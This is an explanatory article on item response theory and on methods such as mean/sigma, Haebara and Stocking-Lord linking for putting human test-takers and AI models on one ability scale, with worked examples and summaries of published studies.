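# Linking human test-takers and AI models on one item response scale

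## Item response models and why their scales need linking

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical methods for analysing test results. It uses a record of who answered which question correctly to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, or item, all on one scale. Testing agencies use it to compare students who sat different exams. More recently, researchers have treated AI models as test-takers too, so some scales are now built from people's answers and others from models' answers. Each scale has its own zero and unit, so numbers on one can't be compared with numbers on another until they are converted to a common scale.

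The conversion matters for research on how models learn. Training a model usually requires correct answers, but answers to hard problems are expensive to obtain and sometimes wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that people who hold a PhD or are studying for one can err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems. Researchers can instead train a model on problems that people can label reliably, then test whether the skill carries over to harder ones. This carry-over is called easy-to-hard generalization.

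Hase and colleagues measured language models' accuracy on hard questions without any training examples, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard ones. The models had up to about 70 billion parameters, and the questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Training on easy questions usually produced between 70% and 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. The researchers cautioned that the benefit may begin to decline once the gap between training and test difficulty is large enough.

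We need a measure of difficulty to say how large a gap is, but most measures in use don't work for problems beyond human ability. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade and expert ratings. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. A grade or a contest level depends on people who can solve the problem or at least judge it, so nobody can assign a school grade to a problem that no person has solved.

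Difficulty measured on models has no such limit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently gets it right. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied IRT to public leaderboard results, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets. They sorted the items of each dataset into ten bins of rising difficulty, trained models on one bin and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less as the gap in difficulty widened. At wide gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than it had before training. This result is less hopeful than the one from 2024, and Kordi and colleagues suspect that studies in this literature disagree partly because of reliance on human judgments of difficulty.

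A scale in model units can keep rising as long as some model solves the items, but it cannot measure how far a problem lies beyond the hardest one a person can solve. Measuring that distance requires a scale that keeps human units and continues past the human range.

### The logistic models

The usual item response models give the probability of a correct answer as an S-shaped function of ability. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter, writes the three common versions as one equation:

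P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−D·a·(θ − b)])

Here P is the probability that a particular test-taker answers a particular item correctly, exp is the exponential function, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty b is its position on the same scale as θ, and its discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises near b. The guessing parameter c is the value the probability approaches at very low ability, for instance about 0.2 on a multiple-choice item with five options. D is a constant that some authors set to 1.702, which brings the curve close to a cumulative normal distribution, and others set to 1. The formulas below set D to 1 and omit it.

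The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) uses a, b and c. The two-parameter version (2PL) sets c to zero, so a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The one-parameter version (1PL) also gives every item the same discrimination. If that discrimination is 1, the model is called the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − b, measured in logits. A test-taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, of answering it correctly.

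Suppose a test-taker with θ = 0.5 answers an item with a = 1.2 and b = 1. Under the 2PL, a(θ − b) = 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.6, so the probability of a correct answer is P = 1 / (1 + exp[0.6]) = 1 / 2.822, or about 0.35. If the item allows guessing with c = 0.2, the 3PL gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.354, or about 0.48. With guessing, b is no longer the ability at which P = 0.5. For this item, P is 0.6 at θ = b.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

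The data form a table with one row per test-taker, one column per item, and a 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) in each cell. The abilities and difficulties are unknown. For any trial set of values, the item response model gives each cell a probability, which is P if the answer was right and 1 − P if it was wrong. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and estimation means finding the values that maximize it. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, call the estimation of item parameters "calibration".

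A low score can come from a weak test-taker or from hard items, but comparisons within the rows and columns of the response table separate the two. Suppose 60 test-takers solved item 1 and missed item 2, while 20 did the reverse. In the 1PL with a = 1, the ratio of the probabilities of these two outcomes is exp(b₂ − b₁) for every test-taker, because θ cancels. The estimate of b₂ − b₁ is therefore ln(60/20), or about 1.1 logits, regardless of the 80 test-takers' abilities.

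Abilities are estimated in a similar way. Suppose three items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and someone answers two of them correctly. In the 1PL, the best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. At θ = 0.8, the probabilities of a correct answer are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2. This estimate is the same whichever two items the person solved, but in the 2PL it depends on which two, because a correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination.

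If the same person had answered all three items correctly, no finite θ would fit, because the probabilities approach a sum of 3 only as θ goes to infinity. Moses notes that maximum-likelihood estimates do not exist for all-right or all-wrong patterns. Likewise, an item that everyone in the sample missed has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty. Bayesian methods do return a finite estimate in these cases because they combine the responses with an assumed distribution of abilities or difficulties, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

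Large testing programmes split estimation into two stages, which van der Linden and Barrett (2015) describe in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*. The first stage treats abilities as random draws from a population, typically a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimates only the item parameters. The second stage holds those parameters fixed and estimates each test-taker's ability. The mean and standard deviation chosen in the first stage determine what every number on the finished scale means.

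### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The 60-to-20 comparison gave the distance between two items and said nothing about where either of them lies. Add 5 to every difficulty and every ability, and all the predictions stay the same. The unit is just as free. Choose any positive number A and any number B, and replace

θ by A·θ + B, b by A·b + B, and a by a/A.

The term inside the exponential becomes

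(a/A) × [(A·θ + B) − (A·b + B)] = (a/A) × A × (θ − b) = a(θ − b).

B cancels in the subtraction and A cancels in the multiplication. The guessing parameter c does not change at all. Here is the 2PL example from above in three sets of units:

| Units | θ | b | a | a(θ − b) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.354 |
| A = 2, B = 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.354 |
| A = 100, B = 500 | 550 | 600 | 0.012 | −0.6 | 0.354 |

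All three rows predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of response data could distinguish between them. The standard name for this is scale indeterminacy, which a 2003 technical report from the testing company ACT uses. Van der Linden and Barrett proved that if two calibrations of the 3PL give the same probabilities, their parameters can differ only by a transformation of this kind, so two constants are enough to convert one calibration to the other.

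That simplicity depends on the logistic curve. Choi (2026) points out in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that any strictly increasing transformation of ability, even one that stretches one end of the scale, leaves the likelihood unchanged if the item curves are transformed to match. Analysts rule out such stretching by requiring logistic curves. They can test that choice against responses in the range where test-takers succeed on some items and fail on others. Far above the most able test-taker, they have nothing to test it with, so a "logit" there is an extrapolation of the curve.

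The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit, so analysts have to set them by convention. The most common convention is to set the calibration sample's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a method for turning a language model's judgments of documents into scores, instead sets the average difficulty to 0 and the average discrimination to 1. In the Rasch model, the fixed discrimination sets the unit, so only the zero remains to be chosen. Even then, a logit is the same unit in two groups only if the items discriminate equally sharply within both.

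Under the common convention, θ = 0 is the ability of the average member of the sample. As Choi puts it, this is a statement about "the other people" in the sample, and it gives no direct information about what the average member can do. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) made the same point early in the application of IRT to language software, explaining that an ability estimate is on the scale of the population whose answers set the item parameters.

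An item difficulty of b = 1 means something different in a calibration on students than in a calibration on language models. If ability is scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as is common, and there is no guessing, a student one standard deviation above the student average has an even chance of solving an item with b = 1 in the student calibration. In the model calibration, b = 1 is instead the difficulty at which a model one standard deviation above the model average has an even chance. Using the same convention for both groups does not put them on a common scale, because each scale's zero and unit still depend on its own group's average and spread. Wallin and Huang (2026) state the general rule in *Differential Item Functioning* that conventions applied within each group do not by themselves establish a common metric.

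### What linking does

Linking means finding the A and B that convert one calibration's units into the other's. Suppose the models in a sample average two student standard deviations above the student mean and have half the students' standard deviation. Then A = 0.5 and B = 2, and an item with b = 1 on the model scale has a difficulty of 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5 in student units. If both items have a discrimination of 1 in student units, the average student has a 27% chance of correctly answering an item with b = 1 from the student calibration and an 8% chance for an item with b = 1 from the model calibration. On the model scale, the item from the student calibration has b = −2, so it is easy for almost every model in the sample.

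A and B are not known beforehand, and analysts can estimate them only if the two response tables share some test-takers or items. TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science achievement in the fourth and eighth grades, links each round's scale to the previous one through students whose results exist in both sets of units. According to Bezirhan and von Davier in *TIMSS Achievement Scaling Methodology*, analysts recompute the previous round's proficiency values under the new calibration, then derive the two constants by comparing the mean and standard deviation of these values with the published ones. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) instead uses shared items, which psychometricians call anchor items, and chooses the constants that bring the items' curves as close together as possible. Anchor items are the natural choice for linking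 people and models, because the two groups have no test-takers in common but can easily answer the same questions.

### The assumptions

A pair of constants can convert one scale into another only if both scales measure the same thing in the same way. Whether they do depends mostly on three assumptions.

The first assumption is unidimensionality, which means that a single number per test-taker accounts for the chances of success on every item. It can hold well enough for a broad subject such as school mathematics, if algebra and geometry skills are closely correlated. It would fail for a test that mixed mathematics with motor skills. It can also hold among people and fail among models, if two skills are correlated in people but not in models.

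Local independence means that, once ability is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. If a test-taker of a certain ability has a 0.5 chance of answering each of two items correctly, the chance of getting both right must be 0.25. The likelihood calculation depends on this condition because it multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers. Two questions about the same reading passage often break the condition, since anyone who misreads the passage tends to miss both. Leaked test questions could also break it for models, because a model that saw one benchmark item during training has probably seen others, and its correct answers then cluster in ways that ability does not explain. The likelihood also treats the test-takers, which are the rows of the table, as independent of one another. This is doubtful for a dozen models that developers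 fine-tuned from the same base model.

Putting people and models on one scale relies on measurement invariance, the assumption that a person and a model with the same ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly. Equivalently, each item's parameters are the same in both groups once they are in common units. An item violates this assumption if it is harder for one group at equal ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning (DIF). Wallin and Huang stress that a difference in average scores does not violate it, because one group may be more able. TIMSS builds the assumption into its calibration by giving each item one set of parameters for all countries while letting each country have its own distribution of ability.

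There is more reason to doubt that item difficulties are comparable between people and language models than between countries, where the groups are at least all schoolchildren. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulties with human-oriented measures and found mostly weak correlations. In MATH, the correlation was 0.56 with answer length but −0.08 with the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the correlation with reasoning steps was 0.49. This evidence is indirect because grade levels and step counts are proxies for how difficult people find the items. A proper test of invariance would compare difficulties estimated from people's answers with those estimated from models' answers to the same items.

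Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, reviewed psychological testing of language models and concluded that IRT could put models and humans on a unified scale, even when they answer different items, but that this potential was "largely untapped". They also pointed out that nobody has defined the population that a sample of language models represents, whereas a sample of students can represent a known population, such as a country's eighth-graders. A model's results can shift with the wording of a prompt, and the population of models changes with every release. If a scale's zero point is set at the average of the models on a leaderboard, it depends on which models people submitted.

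## Scoring models on a scale calibrated with people

Once researchers have estimated a test's item parameters from human responses, they can place an AI model on the same scale with fixed-parameter scoring. They hold the item parameters at their human values, as testing programmes do when they score students, and estimate only the model's ability, θ. This works with a single model, and its score doesn't depend on which other models are tested, because the human sample alone sets the scale's zero and unit.

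### From answers to an ability

The researcher first collects a, b and, for multiple-choice items, c from the human calibration, along with the value of D that the testing agency used. Leaving out a D of 1.7 would make every curve too flat. The model then answers the same items, and someone marks each answer 1 or 0 by the rules that applied to people. Finally, the researcher finds the θ at which those marks are most probable.

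Suppose four items have difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2 and discriminations 1, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.2 in a 2PL calibration on students, whose abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model solves the first three items and misses the fourth. At any trial θ, the likelihood is P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × (1 − P₄). The table gives this likelihood at six values of θ, along with the likelihoods of two other possible records for comparison.

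| Trial θ | Misses only item 4 | Solves all four | Misses only item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.104 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| 1.66 | 0.326 | 0.217 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.621 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.932 | 0.002 |

For the model that misses only item 4, the likelihood peaks at θ = 1.66. In the 2PL, the peak lies where the sum of a·P over all items equals the sum of a over the items solved, here 1 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. At θ = 1.66, the four probabilities are 0.93, 0.92, 0.63 and 0.40, and their sum weighted by discrimination is 3.3. The model is therefore 1.66 student standard deviations above the student mean.

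The standard error is 1/√(Σ a²P(1 − P)), or about 1.2, so the 95% interval is roughly −0.7 to 4.0. Four items are far too few for a useful score. Items reduce the standard error most when their difficulty is near the model's ability, and very easy items barely reduce it.

### How ability differs from percent correct

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, by John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu, appears to have been the first paper to score a language system in this way. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used two sets of 90 sentence pairs. In one set, all five of the original annotators had agreed on each label, and in the other, four of the five had. The researchers recruited 1,000 crowd workers for each set, of whom 976 and 983 passed the attention checks. Pairs with different labels measured different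 abilities, so the researchers built separate scales. After they removed items that fitted poorly or barely discriminated, 124 items remained on five scales.

They then scored an LSTM, a type of neural network that predates today's language models. On the implication pairs with unanimous labels, its accuracy was 96.5%, but its θ was −0.13, at about the 45th percentile of the crowd workers. It got only 78.9% of the contradiction pairs with four-to-one labels right, yet its θ on them was 1.78, at the 96th percentile. The implication items were very easy for people. All had difficulties below −1.89 and discriminations of at least 0.78, so the average worker had at least an 81% chance of answering each one correctly.

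Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Taschetto and Fileto, 2025) scored ten models on 358 items from the 2022 and 2023 editions of ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, using the official 3PL parameters. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both answered about 75% correctly, but their θ values were 1.73 and 1.27. The strongest model, o3, answered 94% correctly and had a θ of 2.74. A comparison group of 665,421 human candidates averaged 39.8% correct.

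Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) made the fullest comparison with human populations in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*. They used 88 items released from the TIMSS 2011 eighth-grade mathematics test and their published parameters. The 48 multiple-choice items followed the 3PL and 30 open-ended items the 2PL. The other ten allowed partial credit, so they needed an item response model that assigns a probability to each possible score. The human populations came from 56 countries and regions, each typically represented by about 4,000 students from 150 schools.

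More than a third of the items contained images, so Fang and colleagues chose four models that could process them: GPT-4 with Vision (GPT-4V), Gemini-Pro-Vision, Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so their ranks can't be used to judge current models, but the way the choice of score changed the conclusions still matters.

To allow for the effect of prompt wording, the researchers gave each model the test under 11 versions of the general instructions, the original and ten slight variants, such as one with a heading in lower case. They marked the answers by hand with the TIMSS rubrics and estimated θ by maximum likelihood for each version. They averaged the 11 estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error so that more precise estimates counted for more.

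GPT-4V ranked first on both percent correct and θ, ahead of every population's average. Switching from percent correct to θ changed some of the ranks below it. Hungary fell five places, Gemini-Pro-Vision rose one, and Singapore and Chinese Taipei swapped places. Fang and colleagues argue that the changes were modest because TIMSS items are of high quality, and that a test with items of uneven quality would produce larger ones. This is plausible, but they had no such test for comparison.

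The confidence intervals changed more. On the θ scale, they were usually wider for the human populations and generally narrower for the models. GPT-4V was significantly ahead of South Korea, the best human population, on percent correct (t = 3.19, p < 0.01), but not on θ (t = 1.25, p = 0.24). Fang and colleagues conclude that percent correct suggests superhuman performance, but they reject that interpretation based on the θ estimates.

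That conclusion is too strong, because a p-value of 0.24 doesn't show which of the two is ahead, and GPT-4V's estimate was still the higher one. "Superhuman" also overstates what it means to beat a country's average eighth-grader, since many students there score well above average. Both tests had about 10 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of prompts, which suggests that most of the uncertainty came from the spread of GPT-4V's 11 estimates. All 11 use the same 88 items, so averaging them does little to reduce the error from the choice of items.

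Contamination is harder to rule out. Fang and colleagues thought the models were unlikely to have seen the items in training, partly because none recognised the items' ID codes, but a model could have learned a question without learning its code.

### Perfect scores

The model in the table that solves all four items has no finite maximum-likelihood ability estimate, so its answers can only put a lower bound on its ability. A model with ability below θ = 0.7 would have less than a 5% chance of solving all four, so this model's ability is probably above 0.7.

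Bayesian scoring, which here averages over the possible abilities, is one way to get a finite number. The four correct answers give θ = 1.4 if the assumed ability distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and θ = 2.8 if the standard deviation is 2. Another option, weighted likelihood estimation, multiplies the likelihood by a factor that shrinks where the items carry little information, and gives about 3.2 for the same answers.

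In the ENEM study, which used real exams, o3 answered every human sciences question correctly but still received a θ of 2.69, because Taschetto and Fileto followed the official scoring method, which assumes that ability is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A much more able model with a perfect score would have received the same θ. Just below a perfect score, θ can depend heavily on which item a model misses. Both o1 and o3 Mini answered 44 of the 45 questions in that subject correctly (97.78%), but their θ values were 1.96 and 2.46.

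Perfect scores are especially likely when the people in the calibration are children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six multiple-choice tasks covered mathematics, matrix reasoning, theory of mind, mental rotation, sentence understanding and vocabulary. Most tasks used a Rasch model calibrated on the children, with a minimum success rate for guessing, and mental rotation used a 2PL model.

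The test software gave harder questions to more able children, so their raw percentages weren't comparable. Tan and colleagues used the children's abilities and the item difficulties to predict how often the children would have solved each item, including those they never saw. They compared these predictions with the models' accuracy over at least ten runs per item. This design converts the children's results to percent correct, the measure used for the models, instead of estimating the models' ability (θ).

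Maximum-likelihood scoring would have failed for some of these models. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the retained mathematics items correctly, so their answers set no upper limit on their ability. In mental rotation, every model scored close to chance. When guessing alone can explain a model's answers, they can rule out high ability but cannot distinguish low ability from very low ability.

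### Answer patterns that do not fit the human curves

A finite θ can also be misleading. The model in the last column of the table misses the easiest item and solves the three harder ones. Its likelihood peaks at θ = 1.95, higher than the 1.66 of the model that misses only the hardest item, because item 4 has a higher discrimination than item 1. But a person at θ = 1.95 would have a 95% chance of solving the item that this model missed. Its peak likelihood is only 0.016, about a twentieth of the other model's 0.326. From the two θ values alone, we would wrongly predict that the model that missed the easiest item is more reliable on easy items.

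Person-fit statistics measure this kind of mismatch. The simplest, G, counts the pairs of items in which the test-taker missed the easier one and solved the harder one. The model that missed only item 1 has three such pairs, the most possible with three correct answers out of four, and the model that missed only item 4 has none. G* divides the count by its maximum, so the two models score 1 and 0. A related measure, U3, also runs from 0 to 1, and ZU3 is U3 standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

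When Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson repeatedly gave ChatGPT multiple-choice chemistry exams, it sometimes missed every easier question and solved every hard one, according to Florida State University. Sorenson and Hanson used Rasch fit statistics to detect ChatGPT use with almost 100% accuracy.

*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) tested the idea on the chatbots ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and a 20-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 examinees. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, and the researchers mixed its 20 records with those of 380 people. On both tests, all three chatbots had significantly higher values than the people on all four statistics. The chatbots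 also differed from one another, so they don't share one typical "AI pattern".

The significance levels probably overstate the evidence, since 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test-takers. The differences also shrank as the chatbots' share of the sample grew, and at 25% most were no longer significant. One reason is that the order of difficulty comes from the whole sample, so the chatbots' answers start to shape the standard they are compared against. Another is that only 60 people remained in the sample at 25%. Anyone scoring a model on a human scale can avoid both problems by taking the order of difficulty from the people alone. A high value still needs interpretation, since a learning disability can produce one in a person, as Strugatski and Alexandron note.

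Misfit can come from combining several skills in one score. In the ENEM study, GPT-4o answered 96% of the human sciences questions correctly but only 30% of the mathematics questions, with θ values of 1.94 and −0.30. Its overall θ of 1.73 greatly overstates its mathematics ability. More oddly, Llama 4 Scout solved 27% of the mathematics questions and received a θ of 0.92, while Llama 4 Maverick solved 32% and received −0.52. Under the 3PL, a model with fewer correct answers can receive a higher θ, depending on which items it solves, but a gap this large is a reason to check the answer patterns. Taschetto and Fileto left plots of item and ability fit for future work.

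The probabilities a model assigns to answer options are also evidence of how well it fits the human scale. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) treats a model as one imaginary test-taker and compares the probability the model assigns to each correct option with the probability given by the item curve fitted to human responses. This can show when a model is nearly certain of its answer on items that a person of the same ability would often get wrong.

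Answers can also fit a scale too well. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated whether they could do 14 tasks on computers and mobile devices without help. The researchers calibrated a Rasch-type scale with four answer categories on these ratings and fixed its parameters. They then had the language model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 fictional people whose age, education, region and sex matched the population.

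On the seven computer items, the personas averaged 2.42 logits higher than the people, and their standard deviation was 0.62 times as large. On the mobile items, they averaged 0.85 logits higher, and their standard deviation was 0.73 times as large. About 14% of the people chose the lowest category for every computer item, but no persona did. Song and Hong note that Liu, Bhandari and Pardos also found a narrower spread among language models on algebra questions scored right or wrong.

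The survey recorded people's own reports of their skills, and the model guessed what a described person would report, so the 2.42 logits do not measure how well the model can use a computer. The result does show that a fixed human scale can reveal differences that other statistics miss. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a test's internal consistency, was 0.94 for the personas and 0.97 for the people, which would suggest that the two sets of answers were equally good.

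The fit statistics, however, showed that the personas' answers did not vary as the human curves predict. Infit compares the squared gaps between actual and expected answers with the size that the item response model predicts, and its expected value is 1. For 12 of the 14 items, the personas' infit was between 0.45 and 0.68, so their answers were much more predictable than the human curves imply. The other two items, both about scanning for malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78 because the language model treated this task as far harder than people did. Fixing item difficulties at their human values biases the estimate of a model's ability, θ, when items are harder for models than for people of equal ability.

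### Items without a human difficulty

Fixed-parameter scoring puts models on the human scale, but it can't estimate the difficulty of an item that hasn't been calibrated with people. Suppose the model with θ = 1.66 also attempts a fifth problem that the students were never given. That problem has no response curve fitted to human data, so the likelihood has no term for it, and θ stays at 1.66 whether or not the model solves it. Giving the problem to the students would yield a finite maximum-likelihood difficulty only if at least one of them solved it.

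The lack of harder items also makes high scores imprecise. With the same four items, the standard error rises from 1.2 at θ = 1.66 to 3.9 at θ = 5, where even the hardest item is three student standard deviations below the model. Adding items of the same difficulty would reduce the error only slowly, because a model at θ = 5 solves an item with b = 2 and a = 1.2 about 97% of the time.

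## Linking two scales through anchor items

A calibration on models can estimate the difficulty of a problem that no student solved, as long as some models solve it and others miss it. Anchor items, which appear in both the test given to people and the test given to models, make it possible to convert that difficulty to the human scale. Researchers calibrate the two tests separately, estimate the linking constants A and B from the anchor items, and apply them to every item in the model calibration, including those that people never answered.

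*IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991), a teaching module on making test scores comparable, describes two designs that need no anchors: one group takes both tests, or random halves of one population take one test each. Neither works for people and models, which share no test-takers and aren't random samples of one population. That leaves the anchor design, which Cook and Eignor consider the hardest to carry out well. Its quality depends on how similar the groups are, how similar the tests are, and how good the anchors are. People and models are very different groups, and a test with problems beyond human ability is very different from one that people can take, so the quality of the link depends heavily on the anchors.

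Calibration is easier to organise for models because every model can answer every item, so a single calibration can cover both the anchors and the hard problems. If a benchmark is too large to calibrate at once, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes how to calibrate it in parts and link the parts through the models, since the same models answered every part.

### Mean/sigma linking

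An anchor that behaves the same way in both groups has a human difficulty equal to A times its model difficulty, plus B. Estimation error means that no single A and B will fit every anchor exactly, so analysts need a rule for choosing them. Mean/sigma linking, the simplest common rule, gives the anchors' converted difficulties the same mean and standard deviation (SD) as their human difficulties:

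A = SD(b_human) / SD(b_model)

B = mean(b_human) − A × mean(b_model)

The means and standard deviations are calculated from the anchors only. Suppose four anchors have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the human calibration and −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −1 in the model calibration. The human values have a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 1.118, and the model values have a mean of −1.75 and an SD of 0.559. So A = 1.118 / 0.559 = 2, and B = 0.5 − 2 × (−1.75) = 4. The model calibration also contains a hard problem that only models have solved, with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2.

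| Item | Difficulty on the model scale | Converted to human units (2b + 4) | Difficulty from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Anchor 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchor 3 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchor 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard problem | 1 | 6 | none |

The hard problem's difficulty becomes 6 on the human scale, and its discrimination becomes 2/2 = 1. A person at θ = 3 has a 1 / (1 + exp[3]), or 4.7%, chance of solving it. If ability is normally distributed, only about one in 740 people is more able than that. If both calibrations set mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, the constants also mean that the average model is four human standard deviations above the average person and that the models' abilities are twice as spread out as people's.

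Links between human tests usually involve a much smaller shift. In Cook and Eignor's example, 20 shared items have mean difficulties of 0.76 and 0.43 on the two scales and standard deviations of 1.06 and 0.97, which gives A = 1.09 and B = 0.29. They warn that no procedure for equating test scores works adequately when the tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. Linking item parameters is less sensitive to differences in difficulty, but a B of 4 is still far outside ordinary practice.

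The anchors' discriminations provide a check on A. Converting an item to human units divides its discrimination by A, so the anchors' average discrimination in the model calibration should be A times their average in the human calibration. Mean/mean linking estimates A as the ratio of these two averages. If the four anchors average 1 in the human calibration, they should average 2 in the model calibration. If they averaged 1.4 instead, mean/mean linking would give A = 1.4 and B = 2.95, and the hard problem would land at 4.35 instead of 6. Such a large disagreement would suggest that one pair of constants can't describe how the two groups differ.

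### Matching whole item curves

Mean/sigma linking gives every anchor's difficulty the same weight, however poorly the data determine it. In the example, if the easiest anchor has a discrimination of 2 on the model scale, about 97% of models solve it, so in a sample of 100 models its estimated difficulty depends heavily on the three or so that miss it. If the estimate comes out at −3 instead of −2.5, A falls to 1.51 and B to 3.33, and the hard problem's difficulty drops from 6 to 4.8. Yet the error hardly changes the average model's predicted chance of solving the anchor, which goes from 99.3% to 99.8%.

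Weeks (2010), in *plink*, a guide to linking software, points out another limitation of mean/sigma linking, that it ignores the discriminations. Two other methods partly avoid both problems by comparing probabilities instead of parameters. Tomokazu Haebara published one in 1980, and Stocking and Lord (1982) published the other in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*.

Both methods start with a trial A and B and convert each anchor's model parameters to a/A and A·b + B. This gives each anchor two curves in human units: P(θ), from people's answers, and P*(θ), converted from the model calibration. If the link is good, the two curves nearly coincide. A computer then adjusts A and B to minimise one of these totals, written here in a simplified form of the formulas that Battauz (2015), in *equateIRT*, gives side by side:

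Haebara: the sum over θ of w(θ) × Σ [P(θ) − P*(θ)]²

Stocking-Lord: the sum over θ of w(θ) × [Σ P(θ) − Σ P*(θ)]²

Σ sums over the anchors, and w(θ) is the weight given to each ability level. Haebara's method squares the gap between the human curve and the converted curve for each anchor and adds the squares. The Stocking-Lord method first adds up the anchors' curves, which gives the expected number of anchors solved at each ability level, and then squares the gap between the two totals. Suppose that at one ability level the human curve is 0.10 above the converted curve for one anchor and 0.10 below it for another. Haebara's total grows by 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 times the weight, but the Stocking-Lord total doesn't grow because the gaps cancel. The Stocking-Lord fit can therefore be good even when some anchors are much harder for people and others are much harder for models.

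The choice of weights matters more when linking people and models than when linking two groups of students. Robitzsch (2025), in *Information-Weighted and Normal Density-Weighted Haebara Linking*, simulated two groups of at least 500 test-takers who answered 20 or 40 shared items. Weights shaped like a standard normal curve gave smaller errors in A and B than equal weights. But the second group's mean ability was only 0.3 above the first's, so one normal curve covered nearly everyone in both groups.

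In the four-anchor example, it would cover the people and miss most of the models. With the correct constants, A = 2 and B = 4, the anchor with the bad estimate converts to a difficulty of −2 instead of −1. Its two curves differ by 15 percentage points at θ = 0, the average person's ability, but by less than half a point at θ = 4, the average model's ability. The bad estimate would therefore distort the link if the weights were centred on people, much as it distorts mean/sigma linking, but would have almost no effect if they were centred on the models. Weeks also gives a symmetric version of each method, which compares the curves on both scales and adds the two totals. The symmetric version seems the better default when the groups barely overlap, though confirming this would require simulations with groups this far apart.

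### A test with question-answering systems

Uto, Tomikawa and Suzuki (2024) ran an early direct test of the idea in *Question Difficulty Prediction Based on Virtual Test-Takers and Item Response Theory*. They wanted to predict how difficult people would find a new question without trying it on anyone. For each of two datasets, they built 72 question-answering systems by training 12 small language models, such as BERT, on six different amounts of data.

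The researchers placed the systems on the human scale without calculating A and B. First, they fitted a Rasch model to people's answers to estimate each person's ability. Holding those abilities fixed, they estimated the systems' abilities from both groups' answers to the same questions, which served as the anchors. Finally, they fixed the systems' abilities and estimated the difficulty of new questions from the systems' answers alone. People had also answered the new questions, so the researchers could compare these estimates with difficulties based on people's answers.

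One dataset was a vocabulary test that 100 English learners had taken. The other came from SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, and had answers from ten people. Each person answered about 120 of the 570 questions, so each question had answers from roughly two people. Uto and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, each time with a different random split of the questions into anchors and new questions.

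| | Vocabulary | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 10 |
| Anchors per repetition | 45 | 513 |
| New questions per repetition | 5 | 57 |
| Mean correlation with human difficulty (SD) | 0.326 (0.251) | 0.588 (0.054) |
| Mean regression slope (SD) | 0.215 (0.175) | 1.339 (0.125) |

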